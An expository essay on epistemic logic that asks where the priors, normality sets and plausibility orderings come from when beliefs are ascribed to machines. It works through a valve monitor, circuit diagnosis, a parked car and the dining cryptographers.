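# Where a Machine's Priors and Plausibility Orderings Come From When We Ascribe Beliefs to It

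## Knowledge, belief and what a machine's state leaves open

We ascribe knowledge or belief to a machine when we describe it as having information about the world or as taking the world to be a certain way. Engineers do this when they say that a server knows a client has received a file, and language model researchers do it when they ask whether a model believes its own answers. The standard mathematical definition of knowledge requires only a description of the machine's internal states and the situations in which each state can arise. Belief is harder to define because a belief can be false. A definition of belief has to pick out some of the situations that the machine cannot rule out and set the rest aside, so it also requires a set of situations that count as normal, a ranking of situations by plausibility, or a probability measure.

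Ascribing beliefs to a machine requires a prior or plausibility ordering in addition to the machine's state, and it is hard to say where this comes from. Possible sources include the person who builds the model, the machine's possible histories, its stored data, a neural network's activations, a language model's output probabilities, its training and its behavior. If a person has to choose most of the prior or ordering, then "the machine believes this" is partly a convention for describing the machine.

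The definition of knowledge grew out of work on AI and distributed computing in the 1980s. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, contrast two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. In the classical AI approach, a machine knows what it has stored in its data structures, such as a list of logical formulas. In the approach they take up, it knows the information that its state carries, whether or not anything inside it resembles a sentence. They stress that this kind of knowledge is external, meaning that the machine cannot use it to answer questions and that the designer ascribes it when reasoning about the system from outside. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, describes the same stance as the usual one in the logic of knowledge. The modeler, who builds the formal model, has complete access to the agent's state and ascribes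 knowledge to the agent. Aucher cites one view on which anything that processes information, even a thermostat, can have such knowledge.

### Local states, runs and knowledge

In the formal model, an agent can be a program, robot, sensor or person. Its local state at each moment represents all the information it has then. For a program, this might be the current values of its variables. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives the rule of thumb that the local state should include any local information the agent may use when deciding what to do. Everything else that matters, such as messages in transit or the true temperature of a room, goes into the state of the environment.

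A global state is a snapshot of the whole system, made up of the agents' local states and the state of the environment. A run is one complete possible history of the system, a sequence of global states. A run and a time together specify a single situation. An interpreted system is a set of runs plus a rule that determines which basic statements are true in each global state.

Write C(ℓ) for the set of all situations in the system in which the agent's local state is ℓ. Then:

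**The agent knows φ in local state ℓ if φ is true in every situation in C(ℓ).**

Logicians call such a definition computationally grounded, because it interprets statements about knowledge directly in the states and runs of a computing system. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, gives the example of a sender transmitting one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages but never corrupts them. The sender keeps transmitting until an acknowledgment arrives. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgments forever. The sender has four local states (0 or 1, with or without an acknowledgment) and the receiver has three (nothing yet, 0, or 1). That makes twelve combinations, but only six can arise under this protocol.

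Suppose the sender's bit is 0 and no acknowledgment has arrived. Two global states are consistent with the sender's state, one where the receiver has the bit and one where it does not, so the sender does not know whether the bit got through. Once an acknowledgment arrives, only one global state is consistent with the sender's state, and the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver never knows that the sender knows this, because it gets no reply to its acknowledgment.

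Knowledge in this sense obeys the logic S5. Whatever the agent knows is true, the agent knows what it knows, and when it does not know something, it knows that it does not. Philosophers have long objected to the last property, since a person who is confidently wrong usually does not realize that she lacks knowledge. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2018), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledge the criticism but keep S5 on the ground that it captures the information in a state. That seems fair for machines, because nobody who uses the definition supposes that the machine has worked out everything its state implies.

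What an agent knows depends on the runs the modeler has put into the system as well as on its local state, because those runs determine the set C(ℓ). *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, by Halpern, shows this with a program that adds one to y whenever it knows that x is 0. The agent's local state contains y but not x. If the system contains a run for every starting value of x, with y starting at 0, the agent never knows that x is 0, and y stays at 0. If the only initial state has x and y both at 0, the agent always knows that x is 0, and y goes up at every step. The agent starts in the same local state in both systems. Sergot's protocol is sensitive to the modeler's choices in the same way. If the modeler adds one global state in which the sender has received an acknowledgment by mistake, a sender with an acknowledgment no longer knows that the bit arrived.

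Choosing the runs takes judgment. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, a paper on what agents can learn about one another, notes that turning a system's rules into a set of runs is not always straightforward, and that doing so makes the modeler think about which features are essential. But the choice does answer to something. If the channel can in fact produce a false acknowledgment, a model without that possibility is wrong about the channel, and a better engineer could correct it. (In practice modelers leave out remote possibilities on purpose. A model with every conceivable hardware fault in it would leave the machine knowing almost nothing.)

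### Three definitions of belief

Belief needs a way to ignore some of C(ℓ). Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, propose to treat belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. Fix a statement α. The agent believes φ when it knows that α implies φ, in symbols

B φ = K(α ⇒ φ).

The normality set N is the set of situations in which α is true. So the agent believes φ in local state ℓ when φ is true in every situation in both N and C(ℓ). Friedman and Halpern observe in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I* that this account describes what follows from an assumption but not how anyone arrived at it.

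*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025), a paper on procedures that computers use to reach agreement, still uses this definition. An agent believes a statement if it knows that the statement is true provided the agent belongs to a certain group. The group can differ from one situation to the next. If the group is the computers that are working correctly, a computer believes whatever must be true provided that it has not itself failed.

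A plausibility ordering carries more detail. It ranks situations from more to less plausible, and the agent believes what is true in the most plausible situations in C(ℓ). Friedman and Halpern use a general version that assigns a plausibility value to each set of situations. The main requirement is that a set be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. The values need not be numbers, and two of them need not be comparable. An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than its negation. In a finite system, if the values meet a condition discussed below, this is equivalent to φ being true in the most plausible situations. A normality set then corresponds to the most plausible of the situations that the agent cannot rule out.

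The probabilistic definition starts from a probability measure over situations. The agent's credence in φ, its degree of belief from 0 to 1, is the probability of φ given C(ℓ). The agent believes φ when this credence exceeds some threshold. The modeler must now supply both the measure and the threshold.

Thresholds also let an agent believe two statements separately without believing them together, a problem Friedman and Halpern point out for a threshold of 1/2. With three equally likely situations, the statement "It is not the first" has probability 2/3, and so does the same statement about each of the others. The agent therefore believes all three statements, though they cannot all be true. The problem recurs at higher thresholds when there are more situations. With 100 equally likely situations and a threshold of 0.98, the agent believes of each that it is not the actual one.

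Friedman and Halpern consider only plausibility measures that meet a further condition, which keeps beliefs closed under "and". For sets A, B and C with no members in common, if A-or-B is more plausible than C, and A-or-C is more plausible than B, then A alone must be more plausible than B-or-C. Three equally likely situations violate this condition, because A-or-B and A-or-C each have probability 2/3, more than the 1/3 left over, but A alone has only 1/3, less than the 2/3 for B-or-C.

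### A green light and a valve

A monitor in a plant has a light, and its local state is just the color that the light shows. The light is green. Three situations are compatible with that:

- w1: the valve is closed and the sensor is working.
- w2: the valve is open and the sensor is stuck.
- w3: the valve is open and the lamp is miswired.

The monitor knows that the light is green. It does not know that the valve is closed, because the valve is open in w2 and w3. Its beliefs depend on the prior or plausibility ordering that the modeler adds.

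| What the modeler adds | What the monitor believes about the valve |
|---|---|
| Normality set {w1} | It is closed |
| Normality set {w2, w3} | It is open |
| Normality set {w1, w2} | Neither |
| Ordering with w1 above w2 and w3 | It is closed |
| Ordering with w2 and w3 tied above w1 | It is open |
| Probabilities 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; threshold 0.9 | It is closed (credence 0.98) |
| Probabilities 0.04, 0.48, 0.48; threshold 0.9 | It is open (credence 0.96) |

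An engineer would choose {w1} as the normality set because of facts about the plant, which installed the light to show that the valve is closed, and about sensors, which rarely stick. These may be excellent reasons, but they are not in the monitor's local state, which is the same in all three situations, and they do not follow from the list of situations. If the same monitor were in a plant where the sensor had a long record of sticking, the same kind of reasoning would favor a set that contains w2.

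If the normality set is {w1}, the monitor believes that the valve is closed but knows that it does not know this. That sounds odd, and some logicians want a stronger notion of belief on which an agent cannot tell its beliefs from its knowledge. Friedman and Halpern accept the weaker notion because it lets an agent be aware that its beliefs might be false.

If the modeler had left w2 and w3 out of the system, the monitor would have *known* that the valve is closed. For plain statements about the plant, belief relative to a normality set is the same as knowledge in a system that contains only the normal situations. The larger system includes w2 and w3 as possibilities, so the belief can be false there.

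### Why the local state cannot settle it

The valve example generalizes to other systems. Let φ be a statement about the system that does not mention belief. A local state ℓ leaves φ open if C(ℓ) contains a situation u in which φ is true and a situation v in which φ is false.

**Claim.** If ℓ leaves φ open, then one nonempty normality set makes the agent believe φ in ℓ, and another makes it believe not-φ.

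**Proof.** Take {u} as the normality set. The only normal situation in C(ℓ) is u, and φ is true there, so the agent believes φ. Now take {v} instead. The only normal situation in C(ℓ) is v, and φ is false there, so the agent believes not-φ. ∎

Larger normality sets give the same result, so it doesn't depend on the strange choice of a single situation as everything normal. All the situations in C(ℓ) where φ is true form a normality set that yields belief in φ, and all those where φ is false form one that yields belief in not-φ.

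The same argument applies to orderings, since we can rank either u or v above everything else in C(ℓ). It also applies to probabilities, since we can give u a probability above the threshold and spread the remainder over the other situations. In a finite system, every situation can then have a probability above zero, so requiring the agent to give a nonzero probability to everything it cannot rule out would not block the argument.

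The modeler can make this choice separately for each local state. In any one situation the agent has exactly one local state, so C(ℓ) and C(ℓ′) have no member in common when ℓ and ℓ′ differ. The modeler can pick any nonempty part of each C(ℓ) and take all the parts together as the normality set, and what she picks for one local state never disturbs what the agent believes in another. If k local states leave φ open, each of them can come out as belief in φ, belief in not-φ or no belief either way. That gives 3^k possible patterns of belief about a single statement. For a monitor with ten such readings the number is 59,049. (Several agents who share one normality set do constrain one another, because each situation lies in a C(ℓ) for every agent. Separate normality sets for separate agents remove the constraint.)

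Every one of these 3^k patterns satisfies the standard laws of belief. The usual system, KD45, requires that an agent believe the consequences of its beliefs, never believe a contradiction, and have correct beliefs about what it does and does not believe. Logicians usually add that an agent believes whatever it knows and knows what it believes. The patterns obey all of these laws because the agent's beliefs depend only on its local state and rest on at least one situation that it cannot rule out, which is all that the laws require here.

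Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, prove the general result for S5 knowledge and KD45 belief: two models can match in the possible situations, the basic facts and everything the agent knows, and still differ in what it believes. But if a model specifies, for each situation, which situations the agent's beliefs allow, then exactly one S5 relation of indistinguishability fits it. Two situations are indistinguishable to the agent when its beliefs in both allow some common situation. A modeler therefore can't work out a machine's beliefs from what it knows, though she could work out what it knows if she somehow had its beliefs in every situation.

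One way to define belief is as possible knowledge, so that an agent believes φ if it does not know that it fails to know φ. Halpern and colleagues show that this works for S4.4, a weaker logic in which an agent can lack knowledge without knowing that it does. It fails for machine knowledge as defined above, because an agent that does not know φ always knows that it does not. The agent would then believe exactly what it knows, and the monitor would have no belief about whether the valve is closed.

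### When nothing normal fits

The claim requires a nonempty normality set because an empty one would give the monitor contradictory beliefs, but a nonempty set can still do so. Suppose the monitor's light can also flash, and that it flashes only after some component has failed. Suppose too that the modeler's normality set contains only situations in which every component works. When the light flashes, no normal situation is compatible with the monitor's local state. The monitor believes φ exactly when φ is true in every normal situation compatible with that state. Since there are no such situations, this condition holds for every φ, and the monitor believes both that the valve is closed and that it is open.

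The monitor knows that α is false, so K(α ⇒ φ) holds for every φ. Friedman and Halpern exclude the corresponding case for plausibility with a condition they call NORM, which says that an agent may never treat every possibility as completely implausible. The matching requirement for normality sets is that N contain at least one member of every C(ℓ).

To meet that requirement, the modeler has to add some situations with broken components to the normality set. Whether she adds one with the valve open or one with it closed determines what the monitor believes when the light flashes. An ordering avoids the gap because any finite C(ℓ) has most plausible members, but whoever drew up the ordering must already have decided how the various breakdowns compare.

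### What comes from the machine

Friedman and Halpern call the source of plausibility a serious problem for their own framework. They write that it is easy to see where the relations that define knowledge come from, but "the same cannot be said for the plausibility spaces". Two situations stand in the knowledge relation when the agent's local state is the same in both. One can check this by comparing the states, but the comparison doesn't show which situation is more plausible. They propose starting with a prior over runs and conditioning it on what the agent learns, which leaves open where the prior comes from.

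They discuss the assumption that an agent's plausibility measure depends only on its epistemic state. Under this assumption, the monitor has the same plausibility ordering in w1, w2 and w3, since its local state is the same in all three. But the assumption does not determine which ordering that is, so it allows one with w1 on top as well as one with w2 and w3 on top.

Assessing a proposed source of a machine's beliefs therefore means asking what comes from the machine, what the modeler adds, and whether the verdict changes when the modeler chooses differently. In the valve case, the machine and its surroundings supply the green light and the situations compatible with it. The modeler adds the normality set, and the verdict flips depending on which set she chooses. The result of any check on whether the monitor is sincere when it reports a closed valve would also flip with her choice.

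The monitor does, however, believe that the light is green under every normality set that contains at least one of w1, w2 and w3. In general, a machine believes φ under every such choice of normality set exactly when it knows φ. If φ is false in even one situation in C(ℓ), a modeler can take that situation alone as the normality set, and the machine then does not believe φ. So without a reason to prefer some choices to others, the only beliefs that all modelers must ascribe to the machine are the things it knows. To agree on more, they need a fact about the machine that favors one normality set, ordering or measure over the rest.

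## Orderings and priors supplied by the modeler

The simplest source of a plausibility ordering is the modeler. She states which histories of the system she finds more plausible, and this ordering and the machine's local state together determine what it believes. Friedman and Halpern worked out this approach in detail, including how the beliefs change as the machine learns more.

### A prior over runs

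Friedman and Halpern chose plausibility measures because so many other representations of uncertainty are special cases of them or translate into them, including probability measures, possibility measures, preference orderings and Dempster-Shafer belief functions. κ-rankings are a special case that is easy to calculate with. A κ-ranking gives each situation a whole number as its degree of surprise, with 0 for the unsurprising. A set of situations gets the lowest number among its members. The agent believes what is true in all the least surprising situations that it cannot rule out.

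When the agent learns something, its plausibility measure has to change. Probability theory handles this by conditioning, which drops the possibilities that the new information excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. But learning moves the agent to a new local state, and none of the situations compatible with that state were compatible with the old one, so conditioning would leave no situations. Friedman and Halpern avoid this with a four-step construction that ranks runs instead of situations, since a single run can pass through a situation compatible with the old state and later through one compatible with the new.

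1. The modeler gives the agent a prior, here a plausibility measure over all the runs of the system.
2. At time m the agent is in some local state ℓ. Keep the runs that pass through a situation in C(ℓ) and discard the others.
3. Compare the remaining runs exactly as the prior compares them.
4. Replace each remaining run with the situation it has reached at time m. One set of situations is at least as plausible as another if the prior ranks the runs through the first at least as high as the runs through the second.

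The resulting ordering of situations determines what the agent believes at time m.

Friedman and Halpern assume that the agent always knows the time and never forgets an observation. The valve monitor meets neither condition, because the color of its light doesn't show the time or its earlier colors. A monitor that logged each reading with a time stamp would meet both. An agent without a clock can be in the same local state at several times in one run, so the modeler has to decide how to divide the run's plausibility among those times. If the agent forgets observations, runs it had ruled out can become possible again.

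Once the modeler has fixed the prior, she cannot choose what the agent believes later. Friedman and Halpern prove that the ordering at time m + 1 follows from the ordering at time m by moving each situation one step forward along its run and then dropping those that the new observation excludes. The modeler therefore has less freedom than when she could choose normal situations separately for each local state. For example, if the agent believes at one o'clock that the valve is closed, and learns nothing in the next hour, it must still believe at two that the valve was closed at one.

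The method also handles surprising observations. Ordinary conditioning is undefined when the observed event had probability zero, but a plausibility ordering can still rank the remaining runs after an observation rules out all the most plausible ones.

Friedman and Halpern write that they have reduced their original problem to "the simpler question of where the prior comes from", which they admit is far from trivial. They reply that everyone who uses Bayesian methods faces this question, and that many applications have a natural prior or a natural class of priors.

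Requiring that beliefs come from some prior excludes very little. Friedman and Halpern call a system coherent if runs that the agent treats as completely implausible stay that way. They prove that, given a clock and perfect memory, conditioning on a prior in a suitably larger system can reproduce how beliefs change from moment to moment in any coherent system. So a modeler who may enlarge the system can find a prior that produces almost any pattern of belief change, including strange ones.

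The two best-known theories of belief change are belief revision, which treats a surprising observation as a sign that earlier beliefs were wrong, and belief update, which treats it as a sign that the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that both amount to conditioning but start from different priors. Under the prior for revision, only runs in which the facts under discussion stay the same are plausible. The priors for update let the facts change and favor runs in which abnormal events happen as late as possible.

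### Diagnosing a circuit

Friedman and Halpern's circuit diagnosis example is a fair test of the claim that applications have natural priors. An agent sets a circuit's input lines, reads its output lines and tries to work out which components have failed. The agent's local state is the list of tests so far and their results. The environment's state includes the failure set, which is the set of faulty components and never changes. Working components behave as they should, but a faulty one may output anything.

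The agent knows only that the failure set is one that fits all its test results, and usually many sets do. Even if the circuit passes every test, the agent cannot know that it is sound, since a fault might show up only with inputs it has not tried.

To get beliefs, the modeler ranks runs by their failure sets. Friedman and Halpern consider two ways to do it:

- **By number.** One failure set is more plausible than another if it has fewer members.
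- **By inclusion.** One failure set is more plausible than another only if it is a proper subset of the other. Otherwise neither is more plausible.

Suppose a device has five components, and the first test fits a failure set exactly when the set contains component 1 or contains both 2 and 3. Under the ordering by number, {1} is the most plausible failure set, so the agent believes that component 1 has failed and the others work. Under the ordering by inclusion, no set that fits is more plausible than {1} or {2, 3}, and neither of these is more plausible than the other because neither contains the other. The agent therefore believes that one of these two sets is correct but has no opinion on whether component 1 has failed.

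Friedman and Halpern's example of an adder made of five logic gates works the same way. In one test, both outputs are wrong. Ordering the possible failures by the number of faulty gates yields the belief that one particular gate has failed. Ordering them by set inclusion leaves three candidates, namely that gate alone and two pairs of other gates.

Each ordering has an argument from probability behind it. For the ordering by number, assume that components fail independently and that each has the same small probability ε of failing. A particular failure set with k of the n components then has probability

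ε^k (1 − ε)^(n − k).

This makes {2, 3} ε/(1 − ε) times as probable as {1}, a ratio that is 1/99 when ε is 0.01 and approaches zero as ε does. The ordering by inclusion results if failures are still independent but each component has its own small probability of failing, with no assumption about how these probabilities compare. {2, 3} can then be more probable than {1}, and is about 28 times as probable if component 1 fails with probability 0.0001 and components 2 and 3 each fail with probability 0.05. Only comparisons between a set and its subsets hold regardless of how the failure probabilities compare.

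Both orderings have a claim to be the natural prior, since researchers on diagnosis had already used both. Friedman and Halpern trace the ordering by inclusion to work by Reiter. Under either ordering, the agent believes that every component works until the tests rule this out. An agent using the ordering by number also believes everything that an agent using the ordering by inclusion believes, because a smallest failure set that fits the tests cannot have a proper subset that also fits them. Restricting the modeler to these natural priors therefore settles some of the agent's beliefs, but not whether component 1 has failed.

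An engineer could settle that with more information. She might measure the failure rates, or discover that components 2 and 3 share a power supply, so that their failures are not independent and neither argument applies. But the agent's local state contains only test results, not this information about the components.

### After a surprising test

The two agents also change their minds differently. Suppose the result of a second test fits a failure set exactly when the set contains both 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5. Component 1 alone cannot explain this result. The failure sets that fit both tests are those that contain 2 and 3, and those that contain 1, 4 and 5.

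| | Most plausible, by number | Most plausible, by inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | No failures | No failures |
| After the first test | {1} | {1} or {2, 3} |
| After the second test | {2, 3} | {2, 3} or {1, 4, 5} |

The first agent believed that only component 1 was faulty, and it now believes that component 1 works and that 2 and 3 have failed. Friedman and Halpern show that such reversals are typical of the ordering by number. When none of the agent's current explanations fits a new test, the agent adopts the smallest sets of faulty components that fit the whole record. These sets are always larger than the ones they replace and may share no components with them.

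The second agent keeps {2, 3} and replaces {1} with {1, 4, 5}. It still has no opinion about component 1. Friedman and Halpern prove that, under the ordering by inclusion, every new explanation extends one the agent has just discarded.

The agents can revise their beliefs differently even when the first one is not surprised. If the second test had instead fitted every failure set that contains 1 or 4, the first agent would have kept believing that only component 1 had failed, while the second would have replaced {2, 3} with {2, 3, 4}.

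At each stage both agents have the same test record and therefore the same local state. Suppose a diagnostic program prints "component 1 has failed" after the first test. The program believes what it prints under the ordering by number, but not under the ordering by inclusion.

A modeler who cannot decide between the two circuit orderings might supply both. Friedman and Halpern's framework allows this, since an agent can be unsure which plausibility measure is right. (Their example is Alice, who does not know that it rarely rains in San Francisco in summer.) Such an agent believes only what is more plausible than its negation on every measure it considers possible. With both circuit orderings, it would have the same beliefs as the more cautious agent, which orders by inclusion. But the modeler still has to decide which orderings to include. Suppose she added a third, on which {2, 3} is the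 most plausible failure set containing 2, because components 2 and 3 share a power supply. After a test result that fits exactly the failure sets containing 2, the first two orderings yield the belief that component 3 works, while the third yields the belief that it has failed. An agent with all three orderings would therefore have no opinion about component 3.

### Writing the assumption down

Moses and Shoham define belief as knowledge relative to an assumption α, so the modeler supplies a single sentence. If α is "no smaller set of failures fits the tests so far", the agent has the beliefs given by the ordering by number at every stage. If α is "no proper subset of the failed components fits the tests so far", it has the beliefs given by the ordering by inclusion. Friedman and Halpern show more generally that this definition and a plausibility ordering give the same beliefs whenever α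 is true in exactly the most plausible of the situations that the agent cannot rule out.

A modeler might prefer a simpler assumption, such as "at most one component has failed". This works for the first test, after which the agent believes that component 1 has failed. After the second test, the agent knows that the assumption is false, so by the basic definition it believes everything, as the valve monitor did when its light flashed.

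Moses and Shoham have two further definitions that avoid this, which Bulling and Jamroga (2007), in *Agents, Beliefs, and Plausible Behavior in a Temporal Setting*, summarize along with the first:

B₂ φ = K(α ⇒ φ) ∧ (K¬α ⇒ Kφ)

B₃ φ = K(α ⇒ φ) ∧ ¬K¬α

Under the second definition, an agent that knows α to be false believes only what it knows. After the second test, what it knows is that either components 2 and 3 have both failed or components 1, 4 and 5 have all failed. Under the third definition, the agent believes nothing at all. Both definitions remove the contradiction, but unlike an ordering, neither gives the agent a next-best explanation.

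Bulling and Jamroga's own logic puts the assumption inside the formula that the modeler checks. Their models contain a set of plausible paths for each agent, a path being an endless sequence of states that the system could go through. An agent believes what it would know if only plausible paths could occur. An operator called set-pl lets the modeler say which paths these are. The formula

(set-pl γ) φ

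means: suppose that the plausible paths are exactly those that satisfy γ; then φ is true. For a country where it has never snowed, γ might be "it never snows". In the circuit after the first test, if γ is "there is never more than one faulty component", the agent believes that component 1 has failed. If γ is "component 1 always works", it believes that 2 and 3 have failed.

Their example of a guessing game shows how much such an assumption can add to what an agent knows. Two robots each choose a number between 0 and 1, and they win a million euros if both choose 1. The second robot cannot see what the first has chosen. Bulling and Jamroga count only the path where both choose 1 as plausible, reasoning that rational players would choose 1. The second robot therefore believes that the first chose 1, even in the states where the first chose 0.3. Nothing the second robot observes supports this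 belief, which comes from the modeler's view that the players are rational.

Bulling and Jamroga say that a set of plausible paths could come from observation and learning, other agents' reports, game theory or folk knowledge. The logic works the same way whatever the source. Unlike a plausibility ordering, the set has no degrees, so each path is either plausible or not. If no plausible path passes through any state the agent considers possible, the agent believes everything. Bulling and Jamroga therefore guarantee consistent beliefs only in models where this cannot happen.

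Their logic also allows an agent to know something without believing it, which is unusual. An agent may know that an invasion from another galaxy is possible but not believe that it is possible, because the invasion happens only on implausible paths. In Friedman and Halpern's framework, as they normally use it, an agent believes whatever it knows.

A modeler who writes assumptions into formulas can quickly check whether a belief survives a change of assumption. Bulling and Jamroga prove that a computer can check a formula in time proportional to its length multiplied by the number of transitions in the model, which is no worse than for the same logic without plausibility.

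### Describing a prior over infinitely many runs

Friedman and Halpern's construction starts from a ranking of all runs. A run is an endless sequence of states, so even a system with only two states has uncountably many runs, and nobody can write down the ranking run by run.

The problem hardly arises in the circuit. There are infinitely many runs, because each contains an endless series of tests. But the prior depends only on the failure set, and five components have just 32 failure sets. A probability measure over these sets takes 31 numbers, because the 32 probabilities must add up to 1. If the components fail independently, five numbers are enough, and if their failure rates are also equal, one is enough.

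This works because faults in the circuit never change. For systems that do change, Friedman and Halpern (2013), in *A Qualitative Markov Assumption and Its Implications for Belief Change*, borrow the Markov assumption from probability theory. Under this assumption, the probability of moving from one state to another depends only on those two states, not on the time or on how the system reached the first one. The modeler then needs one number for each pair of states. She finds the probability of a finite sequence of states from a known starting point by multiplying the probabilities of its steps.

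Friedman and Halpern prove that plausibility works the same way if it has operations that act like addition and multiplication. Given a starting state and a plausibility for each transition, exactly one prior satisfies the Markov assumption. With κ-rankings, the surprise of a sequence is simply the sum of the surprises of its steps.

They illustrate this with a parked car. The owner leaves it with a full tank at time 0 and finds it in the same place at time 2. At time 3 he discovers the tank is empty. Either the fuel leaked, or someone borrowed the car and brought it back empty. If nothing happens, the surprise is 0. A leak takes one surprising step, and borrowing takes two, since someone has to take the car and then return it.

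| Surprise of a leak | Surprise of taking the car | Surprise of returning it empty | Total for borrowing | What the owner believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Someone borrowed it |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | The fuel leaked |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | One or the other |

All three rows rank the single steps in the same order, with a leak least plausible, taking and returning the car equally plausible, and no change most plausible. The rows still lead to three different beliefs. So the modeler has to specify how much more plausible one event is than another, as well as their order, and people's intuitions about how much are likely to be much weaker than their intuitions about the order.

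Some conclusions hold whatever the numbers are. Suppose the owner comes back at time 3 and the car is gone. Friedman and Halpern show that he believes someone took it while he was away but has no opinion about when. This follows from any Markov prior that makes every change less plausible than no change, provided that beliefs are closed under "and". Under belief update, he instead believes the theft happened just before he noticed it, because belief update's priors put abnormal events as late as possible.

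The Markov assumption restricts the agent's beliefs less than it seems to. Friedman and Halpern prove that, for any fixed number of observations, a Markov prior can reproduce the beliefs that any other prior of this kind would give, if the states are made detailed enough that each one includes its own history. The assumption therefore restricts the agent's beliefs only after the modeler has decided what counts as a state.

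### Whose beliefs these are

It is useful to let the modeler stipulate the prior because other people can then see her assumption and dispute it. They couldn't do this if she left the prior unstated, even though the resulting beliefs would be the same. Someone who doubts that component 1 has failed can see that the conclusion depends on equal failure rates and can look for data on them. With Moses and Shoham's definition, the two circuit agents disagree only because α specifies "no smaller set" for one and "no proper subset" for the other.

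Stipulation also suits engineers' purpose in ascribing knowledge to machines. The designer of a diagnostic system wants to know what its test results support, given what she knows about the parts. Her own prior is the right one for that purpose, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it.

Who supplies the plausibility ordering matters if the question is what the machine itself believes. Friedman and Halpern describe the plausibility measure as subjective, the agent's own estimate of how plausible each event is. In their paper on the Markov assumption, however, they say in one sentence that their approach lets "a user" weigh the possible explanations and in the next that the agent can decide between a gas leak and a borrowed car. This is harmless when a car owner models his own situation, since he is both the user and the agent. But if the agent is a program whose local state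 is a list of observations about a car, only the modeler who entered the plausibilities has taken a view on leaks and borrowing. If we then say the program believes someone borrowed the car, we are reporting what the modeler would conclude from the program's data.

Evidence can support a prior without showing that the agent holds it. In the circuit example, records of past failures might show that the ordering by number is an excellent guide to which components are broken, and a defender of stipulation could cite them to argue that the prior is not arbitrary. But the records are evidence about components. They could show that an agent with these test results *should* believe that component 1 has failed, and they would show this equally well if the agent had never formed a view on the matter.

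## Counting states and using transition probabilities

Instead of supplying a prior, a modeler can try to compute degrees of belief from her description of the system. Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2015) offer two ways to do this in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, using a logic they call COGWED ("doxastic" means "about belief"). They point out that in other formal accounts someone has to provide the weights from outside, for instance from historical data. COGWED computes them either by counting states or from the system's probabilities of moving between states.

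### Counting the states a machine cannot tell apart

Let S(ℓ) be the set of global states in which the agent's local state is ℓ. In the counting version, which extends Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*, the agent's degree of belief in φ is

(number of states in S(ℓ) where φ is true) / (number of states in S(ℓ)).

In a finite system, an agent has degree of belief 1 in exactly the statements it knows and degree 0 in those it knows to be false. For a group, the modeler counts only the states that no member can rule out.

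When its light is green, the valve monitor cannot rule out w1 (valve closed), w2 (sensor stuck, valve open) or w3 (lamp miswired, valve open). Counting states therefore gives it a degree of belief of 1/3 that the valve is closed. This is a strange result for a light that engineers installed to show a closed valve, and it arises because the model includes two states in which the green light is wrong and one in which it is right.

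Counting also ignores how often each state occurs. In Sergot's protocol, a sender that has no acknowledgment yet cannot tell whether the receiver has the bit. Two states are possible, so counting gives the sender a degree of belief of 1/2 that the bit arrived, whether the channel loses one message in a thousand or nearly all of them.

Now suppose the modeler notes that a sensor can stick because of dirt or because of corrosion. The cause makes no difference to the valve or the light, but w2 has become two states, and the degree of belief in "closed" drops to 1/4. In general, if she divides w1, w2 and w3 into a, b and c states, the degree is

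a / (a + b + c).

She can get any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 this way. Dividing w1 into 19 states and leaving the other two whole gives 19/21, or about 0.905, which is enough for belief at a threshold of 0.9. If an irrelevant variable splits each of the three states in two, w1 still gets 2/6, or 1/3. The problem arises when a detail exists in some states but not in others, and faults have many such details.

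The method does better when Chen and colleagues test it on the dining cryptographers, a standard puzzle about anonymity. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency. Each pair tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees are the same or different, except that a payer announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid. The other two then know that a colleague paid but not which one, and counting gives each of them a degree of belief of 1/2 that a particular colleague paid. With n cryptographers, this degree of belief is 1/(n − 1).

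These figures are right because the coins are fair. Suppose the coin hidden from the first cryptographer lands heads nine times out of ten. Given the announcements and the coins she sees, the hidden coin's result determines which of the two suspects paid. If she knows the bias, and the suspects were equally likely to pay, she can name the payer with 90% confidence. Counting still gives 1/2 because the states are the same as before. An engineer who relied on counting would approve a protocol that leaks the payer's identity.

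### Indifference and random worlds

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that counting is essentially the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. They add that equal probabilities also maximize entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The maximum entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, for the three valve states and 2 bits for the four states after the split. Maximizing entropy gives a distribution over a list of states that we must already have chosen.

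*The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes a crude misuse of indifference. A book of unknown color is either red or not red, so the probability that it is red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probabilities that it is black and that it is blue are also 1/2 each, and the three add up to more than 1. COGWED avoids this contradiction because the modeler fixes one list of states for all questions. But a specific way of dividing up the possibilities is not necessarily the right one, as *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues about an indifference principle for people unsure of their place in the world. A rule that gives every face of a die the same probability is specific, but it fails for weighted dice.

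The random-worlds method is a more ambitious use of indifference. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) start from a knowledge base, a set of sentences containing everything the agent knows. A world is a complete description of N individuals, and all worlds are treated as equally likely. To find the degree of belief in φ, they take the worlds that fit the knowledge base, compute the fraction in which φ is true, and find the limit of that fraction as N grows. If the knowledge base contains "about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" and "Eric has jaundice", the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 if we add that Eric is a child.

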